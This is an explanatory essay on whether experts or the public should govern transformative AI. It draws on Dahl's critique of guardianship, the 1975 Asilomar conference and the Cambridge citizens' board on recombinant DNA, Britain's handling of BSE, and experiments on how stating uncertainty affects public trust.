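# Democratic or expert control of transformative AI, and openness about its risks

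## Who decides about transformative AI, and what the public is told

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about whether a small group of experts, executives and officials should decide how far and how fast they go, or whether the public should decide through open debate and elections. In November 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*.

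CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves. In December 2026, executives at the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) still make the main decisions about what to train and when to release it, even as some of them call for a slower pace. The White House and leading companies have released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as voluntary and a path towards self-regulation. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*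 (2026) compares.

### The terms of the argument

In a technocracy, people chosen for their expertise, and not by voters, make the binding decisions. Alfred Moore's *Architects and Engineers* defines it more loosely as any power people exercise through special knowledge or justify by it. The frontier developers fit the looser definition better, because their executives run private firms and no public body chose them for what they know. They also have to satisfy customers and investors. Rogelberg reports that Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". This pressure matters because the best arguments for expert rule depend on experts serving only the public.

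Amodei's concession to Cooper concerned a lack of legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people who must live under it have reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. Legitimacy is separate from being right, so a voter whose party lost the election can think a new tax both foolish and legitimate. An unelected executive could make an excellent decision about AI, and the people it affects could still reasonably ask what gave the executive the right to make it.

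Elections are one source of legitimacy. Another is deliberation, in which people weigh evidence and reasons together before they decide. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, contrasts deliberation with participation through votes, surveys and public comments, which reaches many more people but asks less of each of them. Ordinary people usually deliberate in a citizens' assembly, where members chosen by lottery (sortition) hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the members resemble the population.

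France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, is a well-known citizens' assembly. The organisers matched its 150 members to the French population on six characteristics, including age, education and region. Over seven sessions the members learned about climate policy, debated it and drafted 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass these on "without a filter", but the government's 2021 climate law weakened several of them. Some members also felt that the experts advising them had steered the discussion. An assembly can therefore produce detailed policy on a technical subject, but it still depends on experts, and its recommendations are not binding unless a government chooses to act on them.

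Voters and assembly members can only weigh what they have heard about. Risk communication covers what people who know of a danger tell those exposed to it, and how they tell it. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that citizens need enough information to judge a policy if they are to control it, which requires governments to be open about their decisions. AI companies hold much of the information about AI, and outsiders have reasons to distrust what they release. Shortly before the *60 Minutes* interview, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out by AI without much human involvement. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that the company was using "dubious studies" to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic knew more about the attack than anyone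 else outside the group behind it, but it also competes with the makers of open-source models. Readers who had only the announcement and LeCun's reply had little basis for deciding which to believe.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Much of the disagreement about expert control is over risk assessment and risk acceptance, which are easily confused. Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk acceptance means judging that a given risk is worth taking, which depends on values as well as facts.

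Suppose Ann and Bill agree that a project has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 99% chance of success. Count the benefit of success as 1. Ann thinks the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as success would be good, so for her the project is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, and she wants to go ahead. Bill thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad, so for him the project is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and he wants to stop. They would disagree about whether to proceed whenever one thought the catastrophe was less than 99 times as bad as success was good and the other thought it was more. Neither has made a mistake about the project, and an engineer who confirmed the 1% figure would not resolve their disagreement, because they differ only on how bad the catastrophe would be.

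If better engineering cut the chance of catastrophe to one in 10,000, Bill's sum would come out positive and the two would agree. Expertise matters a great deal because experts can determine the odds and sometimes change them, but it can't settle whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

People who agree on the odds and the stakes can still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, because some aim for the best possible outcome and others want above all to avoid the worst. Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist and one of the main theorists of democracy in the twentieth century, made this point in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile, adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He asked his audience to imagine two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes anyway, it kills virtually everyone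 in the United States. With the second, war is much more likely, but it kills perhaps a quarter of the population. Dahl thought expertise could not settle a choice like that.

He also had some evidence that experts handle such choices no better than other people. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes to fight an unusual flu that threatened to kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Most people chose the first. When the same programmes were described in different words, most people chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This inconsistency counts against the idea that training in a subject makes someone a steadier judge of which gambles to take, though it does not show that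 experts are bad at estimating how many people a flu will kill.

Dahl pointed out that in real policy the probabilities are usually unknown, and people can at best guess at them within a vague range. This is surely true of transformative AI, since there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate. When experts are guessing, their values and temperaments can affect their estimates, so the public has more reason to ask how they arrived at them.

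### Dahl on guardianship

Dahl opposed expert rule, but he set out the case for it about as well as anyone has. He called it guardianship, after the Guardians who rule in Plato's *Republic*. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote as early as 1953 that the political processes of democracy did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. After the 1985 book, he returned to guardianship in *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989), with one chapter presenting the case for it and another criticizing it.

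In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) presents the case for rule by guardians, who accept that everyone's good counts equally but claim to know better than most people what the general good is and how to reach it. They argue that children need guardians, that adults often regret their own choices, and that nearly everyone already trusts surgeons and pilots with their lives. Government is harder than flying a plane, they say, so it should require qualifications too. Nuclear weapons seemed to Dahl the best ground for this argument, because few subjects were as complex and none could affect so many people so badly. Those who favor expert control of transformative AI can make much the same argument about it today.

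Ter-Minassian gives a more recent version of this argument, claiming that scientific truth comes from testing, not agreement, and that expertise rightly overrode public opinion in the Covid-19 lockdowns. But the lockdowns fit this argument poorly, because in most democracies epidemiologists advised and elected ministers gave the orders, which is roughly the arrangement Dahl favoured.

Dahl's first reply is that the analogy with doctors proves less than it seems to. He quotes the old saying that experts "should be kept on tap, not on top". A doctor may know far better than the patient what the illness is, how it will develop and what might treat it, but the patient still decides whether to have the treatment.

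The second reply is about moral competence. Someone had to decide in advance whether the United States should fire back if the Soviet Union had already launched its missiles at American cities, and for what purpose. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at such decisions. They were trained in something else, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense. He also found fault with their technical record. The United States had put several independently aimed warheads on each missile; the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

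A defender of guardianship can answer that these were the wrong guardians, and that we should look for people with both kinds of competence. Dahl's third reply is that nobody knows how to find them. No discipline combines the moral and the technical knowledge, so there is no qualification to check. No regime that claimed to be run by guardians has found a satisfactory way to identify them, train them, or remove bad ones. Someone would have to choose the first guardians, and if those then chose their own successors, the system could decay into rule by a hereditary group. Holding power they cannot lose could also corrupt them. The public can take back authority it delegates to a minister or an agency, but Dahl thought that only a revolution could recover the authority it gives up to guardians.

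Shaveko disputes this in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objecting that governing takes virtues and skills which some people inevitably have more of than others, and on that ground questions the moral case for universal suffrage. The premise is hard to deny, but it is compatible with Dahl's claim that we have no trustworthy procedure for identifying those people and keeping them honest. Samuel Bagg's criticism is more troublesome, though he supports democracy. He finds that the researchers who doubt ordinary citizens' political competence have so far made the stronger case, and that democracy needs a defence which does not rest on the wisdom of the crowd.

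Dahl's own defence has a weak spot where the stakes are highest. He argued that a people which governs itself makes mistakes and learns from them, as individuals do. This works for tax policy. It is not much comfort about nuclear war, or about any technology where the first serious mistake might be the last. (Guardians could of course make that mistake too.)

The position Dahl argued against was also extreme: complete and permanent rule by experts. He had no objection to delegating subordinate decisions, so an expert AI regulator that a legislature can overrule or abolish easily passes his test. But it is hard to see how the decision to build a transformative system could be subordinate, given the definition. The present arrangement is odd by Dahl's standards, since the public has neither delegated this decision to the frontier developers nor given it away. If one of them trains such a system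 before any legislature has taken a position, the company will have made the decision by default.

### Objections to public control, and arguments for it

Most people who want experts to keep control of AI do not argue from Plato. They make practical objections, of which four come up repeatedly:

- Incompetence: most people know too little about AI to choose well between policies for it.
- Panic: people who hear about a frightening risk will overreact, and exaggerated stories about AI will make this worse.
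- Secrecy: some of what voters would need to know is an information hazard, meaning that spreading it could itself do harm, for instance by helping an attacker.
- Slowness: public debate and legislation take months or years, and AI development will not wait for them.

Those who want the public to decide rely mainly on three arguments:

- Consent: people whom a technology could kill or impoverish should have a say in whether anyone takes that risk with them.
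- Disagreement over values: people differ about which risks are worth taking and for what, and expertise gives nobody the authority to settle this for the rest, a point that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp pressed in 2021 about existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future).
- Correction of errors: small groups that work out of public view can miss or hide their own mistakes, and open criticism and elections give outsiders a way to find them and force a change.

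## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and the Cambridge citizens' board, 1974 to 1977

In the 1970s, a conference of molecular biologists at Asilomar, California, judged the dangers of recombinant DNA research. Within two years, a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, none of them a molecular biologist, judged the same dangers. Their records are a fair test of the objection that most people know too little to choose well.

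Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they found enzymes that cut DNA at precise points and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any piece with matching ends. They could splice a gene from a toad, for example, into a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene whenever it multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

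*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the worry about recombinant DNA to a single planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object that these bacteria could grow in people's intestines, and nobody knew whether the virus caused cancer in humans. Berg postponed the experiment. As the technique became easier, other biologists worried that it could make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give harmless ones the gene for a toxin.

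In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood. One kind would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would use DNA from animal viruses. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

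### The conference at Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning this research, and experts who could help assess its hazards. Berg settled the final list. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the conference was over.

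The organisers kept the agenda narrow. They left out biological weapons, which people at the time thought a recent treaty had largely dealt with, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). They also left out the wider ethics of altering living things. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, defended this in a talk that appears in the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She argued that Asilomar was about laboratory safety, and that the moral questions about later uses needed a broader setting and more people. That division was reasonable, but it meant that the research resumed before the broader discussion had made much progress.

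Even public policy, supposedly the purpose of the meeting, got little time. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke there, writes in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that when people asked about policy from the floor, the chairs ignored them or told them to wait until Wednesday night. That night he told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Any lawyer would have found this obvious, but it shocked the audience, and several of the people drafting the conference statement said the next day that the legal session had had a major effect on it. This suggests that the organisers should have given outsiders more than one evening.

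The participants received the 2,500-word statement at 8:30 on the last morning and had to finish with it by noon. People proposed amendments faster than anyone could write them down, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the group was being "railroaded". Only four or five people voted against the statement.

The Asilomar scientists agreed that riskier experiments should have stricter precautions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The third level, for "moderate risk", required gloves, safety cabinets and low air pressure in the room, so that air would leak in rather than out. It also required host bacteria that were less able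 to multiply outside the laboratory, which the scientists called biological containment. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

A National Institutes of Health (NIH) advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. Full guidelines for NIH-supported research followed on 23 June 1976 (National Institutes of Health, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, 1976). By March 1977, Singer said, they covered all federally funded work, and scientists who broke them risked losing their grants. Companies that used only their own money did not have to follow them.

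### Experts judging their own work

Before the conference finished, Science for the People, a watchdog group that included several molecular biologists, had sent an open letter saying that their profession was not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a way to take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

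Dworkin thought the vote could be nearly unanimous only because critics like these stayed away. He compared scientists who set the rules for their own work to foxes guarding a chicken coop, who may behave impeccably but cannot defend themselves against the charge. He also thought the conference, though early, came too late. Nobody there considered giving up the research entirely, because it already existed and people were excited about it.

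Some also doubted whether the right experts were present. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that could cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little. Berg and colleagues partly conceded the point in their statement, writing that molecular biologists do not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory and would need help from people who do. This weakens the case for leaving a new risk to the experts, since the people who invent a technique may know little about the harm it could cause.

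The scientists' expertise also did not settle which risks were acceptable. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people lost their lives in the search for a cure for cancer, it "might be a small price" for the lives saved. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, was less willing to accept this, because the people who died might have had nothing to do with the research or the fame it brought. His objection was about consent rather than biology, and it applies to a whole city as well as to a laboratory cleaner.

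Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the pause, and Singer stood up to ask what had changed in six months. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* explains such disagreements by arguing that, when evidence is thin, people's predictions of hazard depend on how optimistic they are about technology in general.

Fredrickson summarises practical suggestions from Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who later served on the Cambridge board and wrote a history of the dispute, *Genetic Alchemy*. The organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate infectious disease specialists, invited papers openly, and brought in environmental and workplace safety groups. Krimsky admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. They would surely have found it harder to agree on anything in three and a half days.

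The case for Asilomar is still good. The scientists stopped their own experiments before anyone forced them to, let reporters watch, and accepted rules that slowed their work. According to Singer, some later destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar rules because the stricter NIH guidelines prohibited it. Dworkin, though a critic, found it hard to believe that any organiser had benefited from raising the alarm. The conference also shaped the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use.

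There may have been little harm for the rules to prevent. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could easily become a dangerous gut germ. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued its guidelines, argues that nobody should judge the Asilomar conference by whether the hazards feared there appeared. This seems right, but it also rules out the most popular argument in Asilomar's favour, that the scientists regulated themselves and nothing went wrong.

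Restraint was also easier then. Cernea Clark (2025) points out in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetic engineering, adds that private money was rare in the field in 1975 and is now everywhere. AI companies that promise restraint today have much more to lose by keeping that promise than the scientists of 1975 did.

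### The Cambridge board

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. A local weekly had published an exposé, and residents packed City Hall. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the hearing opened with high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land" and that one official came dressed as the American flag.

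Scientists argued on both sides. Harvard researchers said the benefits might include a cure for cancer, while opponents warned that new organisms could escape and infect nearby residents. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and welcomed another dispute. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to Time's *Doomsday*. But respected biologists, among them George Wald of Harvard, also opposed the research.

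After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The moratorium applied to experiments that needed P3 or P4 physical containment, the two highest of the NIH's four levels. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to observe it. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

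Sullivan chose ordinary residents for the board after considering two alternatives, and explained why in a memo that the City of Cambridge (1976) issued that August. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The council had taken up the matter because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so he thought it would be very hard to find well-informed ones who had not already made up their minds, and some had an interest in the research going ahead.

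They were not all that ordinary. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists the nine appointees:

- the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chairman
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
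- a former city councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Krimsky

By the time the board reported it had eight members, and Hayes was its chairman.

Sullivan asked the citizens' board whether experiments at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. Its members were to review the NIH guidelines, containment methods, checks that researchers followed the rules, and plans for accidents such as fires. They could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' biohazard committees, and take questions from residents. Sullivan gave them extensive written material from both sides. He also asked the universities to let the health commissioner attend every meeting of their biohazard committees. Daniel Branton, who headed Harvard's committee, welcomed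 this and thought a citizens' committee was a proper way to decide.

Vellucci wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety before he would vote for the research. Nobody could have given one, and Berg and colleagues had written that few scientists, if any, thought the technique free of risk. By Vellucci's standard, the council would have had to ban the research permanently. The board therefore had to decide how much risk was acceptable, although Sullivan had presented the question as a factual one.

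The citizens' board took about five months instead of the planned two, and the city council extended the moratorium by another three months to match. In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The most important, Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*, was that all P3 experiments use an "EK-2" system, a version of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by another 90 days but got 30. The extension delayed MIT, where some P3 laboratories were ready, but not Harvard, whose new laboratories would not open until about May.

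In February the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance that let the work resume, under standards that *Time* called only slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, the added requirements included specific safety training for workers and seats for representatives of the laboratory technicians on the committees overseeing the research. Technicians would probably have been among the first to fall ill if something had gone wrong, and someone with no knowledge of genetics could have thought of either rule.

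The city continued to supervise the research through a permanent Biohazards Committee. Three members of the old board advised the committee that December, according to the reporter Erik Dahl in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977).

### Whether the residents judged well

Wald and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, were on opposite sides of the dispute, but the board impressed them both. Wald said it had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". His praise is the stronger evidence, because he wanted the research stopped and the board had just recommended that it proceed. Singer told an audience at the National Academy of Sciences that the board's report "must surely quiet doubts" about whether lay people could deal with complex technical issues. She had helped to organise Asilomar and liked the result, so her testimony is somewhat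 weaker evidence.

The board's reasoning about EK-2 is better evidence than anyone's compliments. Meselson thought the requirement excessive. He said the board's rules would be safe even for P4 experiments, and he doubted that any of the other 12 NIH-funded research sites had the requirement. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some experiments down from P4 to P3 laboratories, and that the weaker bacteria would then be an easy extra protection. His concern was sensible, since the NIH rules did loosen, though not substantially until the end of 1978. The precaution also had precedents. The Asilomar scientists had asked for impaired bacteria at their third level of containment, and Hayes said the board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study.

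So the residents could follow a technical argument, borrow a good idea from elsewhere and give a reason for it that a specialist could debate. The board checked and tightened levels of containment that specialists had already spent two years working out, so it did not have to devise a safety system from nothing. This is a smaller achievement than Singer's remark suggests, but it is about what most supporters of public control would ask of lay people.

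The board's membership limits what the case can show about the public at large. Sullivan picked the members, several worked in health, and one knew more about infectious disease than most of the molecular biologists at Asilomar did. Modern citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, and the Cambridge case doesn't show that a random sample of residents would have done as well.

A larger problem is that the danger turned out to be so small. A body judging a new technology can err by forbidding something safe or by permitting something dangerous, and Cambridge tested the board only for the first mistake. The board avoided it even though the city's mayor was talking about Frankenstein, which is evidence against the idea that lay people will simply ban a technology when they hear about a frightening risk. If recombinant bacteria had been able to start an epidemic, the board's recommendation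 might look reckless, although the NIH's specialists would have been just as wrong.

*Who Decides Who Decides?*, published in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1977, argued that a university would very likely set a precedent if it gave up its exclusive right to decide whether to undertake recombinant DNA research. The Cambridge moratorium held up P3 work for about seven months, and the ordinance then let it resume under slightly stricter rules. Apart from the usual competition between laboratories, Cambridge was not in a race that it could have lost through the delay. A council that delayed a leading AI developer for as long would face much louder complaints, and the developer could move its work elsewhere.

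### What the 2025 anniversary meeting said about AI

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. This time the organisers invited regulators, social scientists, artists and students as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the agenda.

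They did not satisfy everyone. CBAN (2025), a Canadian campaign network, joined groups from around the world in warning against letting scientists regulate their own research. Naomi Kosmehl, a campaigner who attended on a grant, summed up the mood in the title of her article in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, "Move fast, don't ask questions" (Kosmehl, 2025).

The meeting produced 27 "entreaties", short statements that each needed the support of at least a tenth of those attending. The one on AI dealt with systems that help design biological molecules. It proposed building safeguards into these systems, keeping confidential records of orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules, and screening those orders better, to catch dangerous designs no one had seen before. It also proposed "data access levels" for AI models, modelled on the biosafety levels that came out of the 1975 conference. Its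 abstract (Bromberg, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*) says that many of the possible safeguards do not yet exist or have not been adequately tested, and calls for national and international regulations and incentives.

An example from the discussions shows why the authors did not want to rely on technical safeguards alone. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, had excluded viruses known to cause disease in humans from its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

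## Mad cow disease in Britain, and experiments on telling people about risk

The Cambridge residents stayed calm about a danger that turned out to be slight. A decade later, British officials reassured the public about mad cow disease, which did turn out to be dangerous, largely because they feared an overreaction. Their choice is a good test of the claim that the public cannot cope with frightening information. Researchers have since tested parts of that claim in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

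### What the government said about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Scientists confirmed the first British cases in December 1986. The disease became an epidemic because the feed industry recycled the remains of dead animals into cattle feed, a practice that nobody had challenged for decades. The government had to work out whether people could catch BSE from beef. Many experts doubted that they could, because they expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had never been known to harm people.

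The government took precautions anyway, ordering abattoirs to keep the parts of the cow most likely to carry the infection out of human food. It also repeatedly told the public that beef was safe, often without adding that this depended on the precautions. According to the Daily Telegraph, an official inquiry criticised two Chief Medical Officers, the government's most senior doctors. It criticised Sir Donald Acheson for not explaining that he considered beef safe only because abattoirs were removing the suspect parts. It also criticised his successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, for saying in 1993 and 1995 that beef was safe without making sure that his words fairly reflected his own view of the risk.

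Ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a link to human health, according to a speaker in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (2001), but they did not tell the public. Evidence grew over the following years that BSE was not behaving like scrapie. The government did not hide this evidence, but it never told people that the disease now seemed more likely to spread to humans, so shoppers could have read every new finding without learning that experts were becoming more worried.

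On 20 March 1996 the government told Parliament that ten young people had contracted a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE (mad cow disease).

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, then led a three-member inquiry that lasted 30 months. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying. It found that officials had sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, and were therefore "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". In its harshest phrase, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry said that officials and ministers had followed "an approach whose object was sedation".

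The BSE Inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had not favoured producers at the expense of consumers, and that the government had sought and followed the advice of independent scientists. This makes the case more awkward for defenders of expert control than a corruption scandal would be, because fairly honest officials with scientific advice misled the public. They did so because they thought people would worry too much.

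### What the reassurance cost

The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had given the public the impression that humans could not catch BSE, and that this was a significant reason people felt betrayed in 1996. They also lost confidence in what the government said about other risks. An AI company that reports a serious incident months late similarly risks its credibility.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. Officials had not told the people who carried out and enforced the safety rules that BSE might infect humans. An abattoir worker who thinks that a rule protects only cattle, or protects nobody, has less reason to cut out every piece of spinal cord. Many officials themselves could see that the risk existed, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", according to the inquiry's report, which The Independent quoted in *Public misled over BSE*.

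Secrecy also kept out people who might have corrected the government's forecasts. Roy Anderson, an Oxford epidemiologist, told the inquiry that between 1989 and 1991 government scientists had several times refused his team access to their data on the spread of BSE. *'Too secret...too late'*, in Times Higher Education, reported that he thought their predictions were too optimistic and their methods limited. Anderson was complaining about rivals, so he may have exaggerated, but outsiders could not check the predictions without the data.

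By the time the inquiry reported, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young, and farmers had lost over 170,000 animals to the disease and many more to precautionary slaughter. Brown and Jones (2000), in *Whitehall condemned over BSE*, called BSE "the country's worst human and animal health crisis". The European Union had banned exports of British beef within days of the 1996 announcement.

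The disease itself caused most of this harm, and candour would not have prevented it. Cattle may have been infected as early as 1970, so people had probably been eating contaminated beef for years before anyone knew BSE existed. Foreign buyers would not have been any keener on British beef if the government had announced the danger in 1988. It is fair to blame the reassurance for the loss of trust, and for some of the lax enforcement and delay.

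The inquiry recommended that governments take precautions when a new disease might affect humans, even before the evidence is conclusive, because "uncertainty can justify action". It also told advisory committees not to water down their risk assessments for fear of alarming people, which The Independent reported had happened repeatedly with BSE. The Food Standards Agency, a new regulator, responded by promising that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", according to Just Food, a trade publication. The government's own response, published in September 2001, had a chapter on openness, risk and uncertainty, according to a minister's answer to the House of Lords in Hansard.

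Around 1990, the government could have said, "We think it is unlikely that people can catch BSE, but we do not know. We have banned the riskiest parts of the cow in case we are wrong. If you want to avoid the remaining risk, do not eat beef." Some families would have given up beef and farmers would have lost money. But the government would have had much less to retract in 1996, and the people eating the beef would have decided for themselves whether to accept the risk. Some might reasonably have refused even a remote chance of a fatal brain disease.

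### Whether people panic

Sociologists who study disasters find people helping strangers, sometimes at the risk of their own lives, more often than they find the trampling crowds of disaster films. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) examines the people in charge, who may fear a public panic, cause one, or panic themselves. It draws partly on Clarke and Chess's own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

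British officials clearly feared a panic, and acting on that fear did harm. Brown and Jones wrote that an obsession with preventing panic had led to long delays in protecting both consumers and the farming industry. In Cambridge, the mayor tried to alarm people about Frankenstein monsters, while the citizens' board calmly read the safety guidelines. In both places the authorities behaved worse than the public they were supposed to protect or represent.

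When the British public did learn of the link to BSE, many people stopped buying beef for a time. This was hard on farmers, but calling it panic would be an exaggeration, because someone who can eat chicken instead gives up very little to avoid a small chance of a horrible death.

Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and they discuss how hard it is to tell when a panic has occurred. Their examples also come from disasters, where the fear is about what crowds will do. People who worry about overreaction to AI usually have in mind a bad law passed out of fear, and evidence about how people leave burning buildings doesn't help much in judging how likely that is. Still, given the disaster research, an official who wants to withhold a warning for fear of panic should have to give some evidence that people will panic.

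### Informing, reassuring and mobilising

Some of the trouble over BSE arose because the government wanted its statements to serve several purposes. A person who talks about a risk may want to inform people so that they can judge it for themselves, reassure them so that they worry less, or mobilise them to act, for instance by getting vaccinated or supporting a law.

A message can serve one of these aims and damage another. "Beef is safe" reassured shoppers for years, but it misinformed them and gave abattoir staff no reason to be careful. A campaigner who wants strict AI laws is tempted to alarm people instead. Saying "AI could kill everyone" may mobilise more people than a careful account of why experts disagree about the odds, but it would inform them less well.

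The severity of these trade-offs is an empirical question. If admitting uncertainty destroyed people's trust, for example, an official would have to choose between being honest and keeping that trust.

### Stating uncertainty

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how telling people that a figure is uncertain affects their trust in it. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

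People's trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when they saw it alone, 4.31 when they saw it with the range and 3.51 when they saw it with the sentence. The drop with the range was too small to distinguish from chance. Only the sentence lowered trust in the people who had written the report, and it did so slightly.

In the pooled data from all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and 0.15 is a small effect.) A range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The results were similar for immigration statistics, a much more contentious subject, and did not depend on what people thought of immigration. The researchers also ran a trial with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website. Those who read that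 unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

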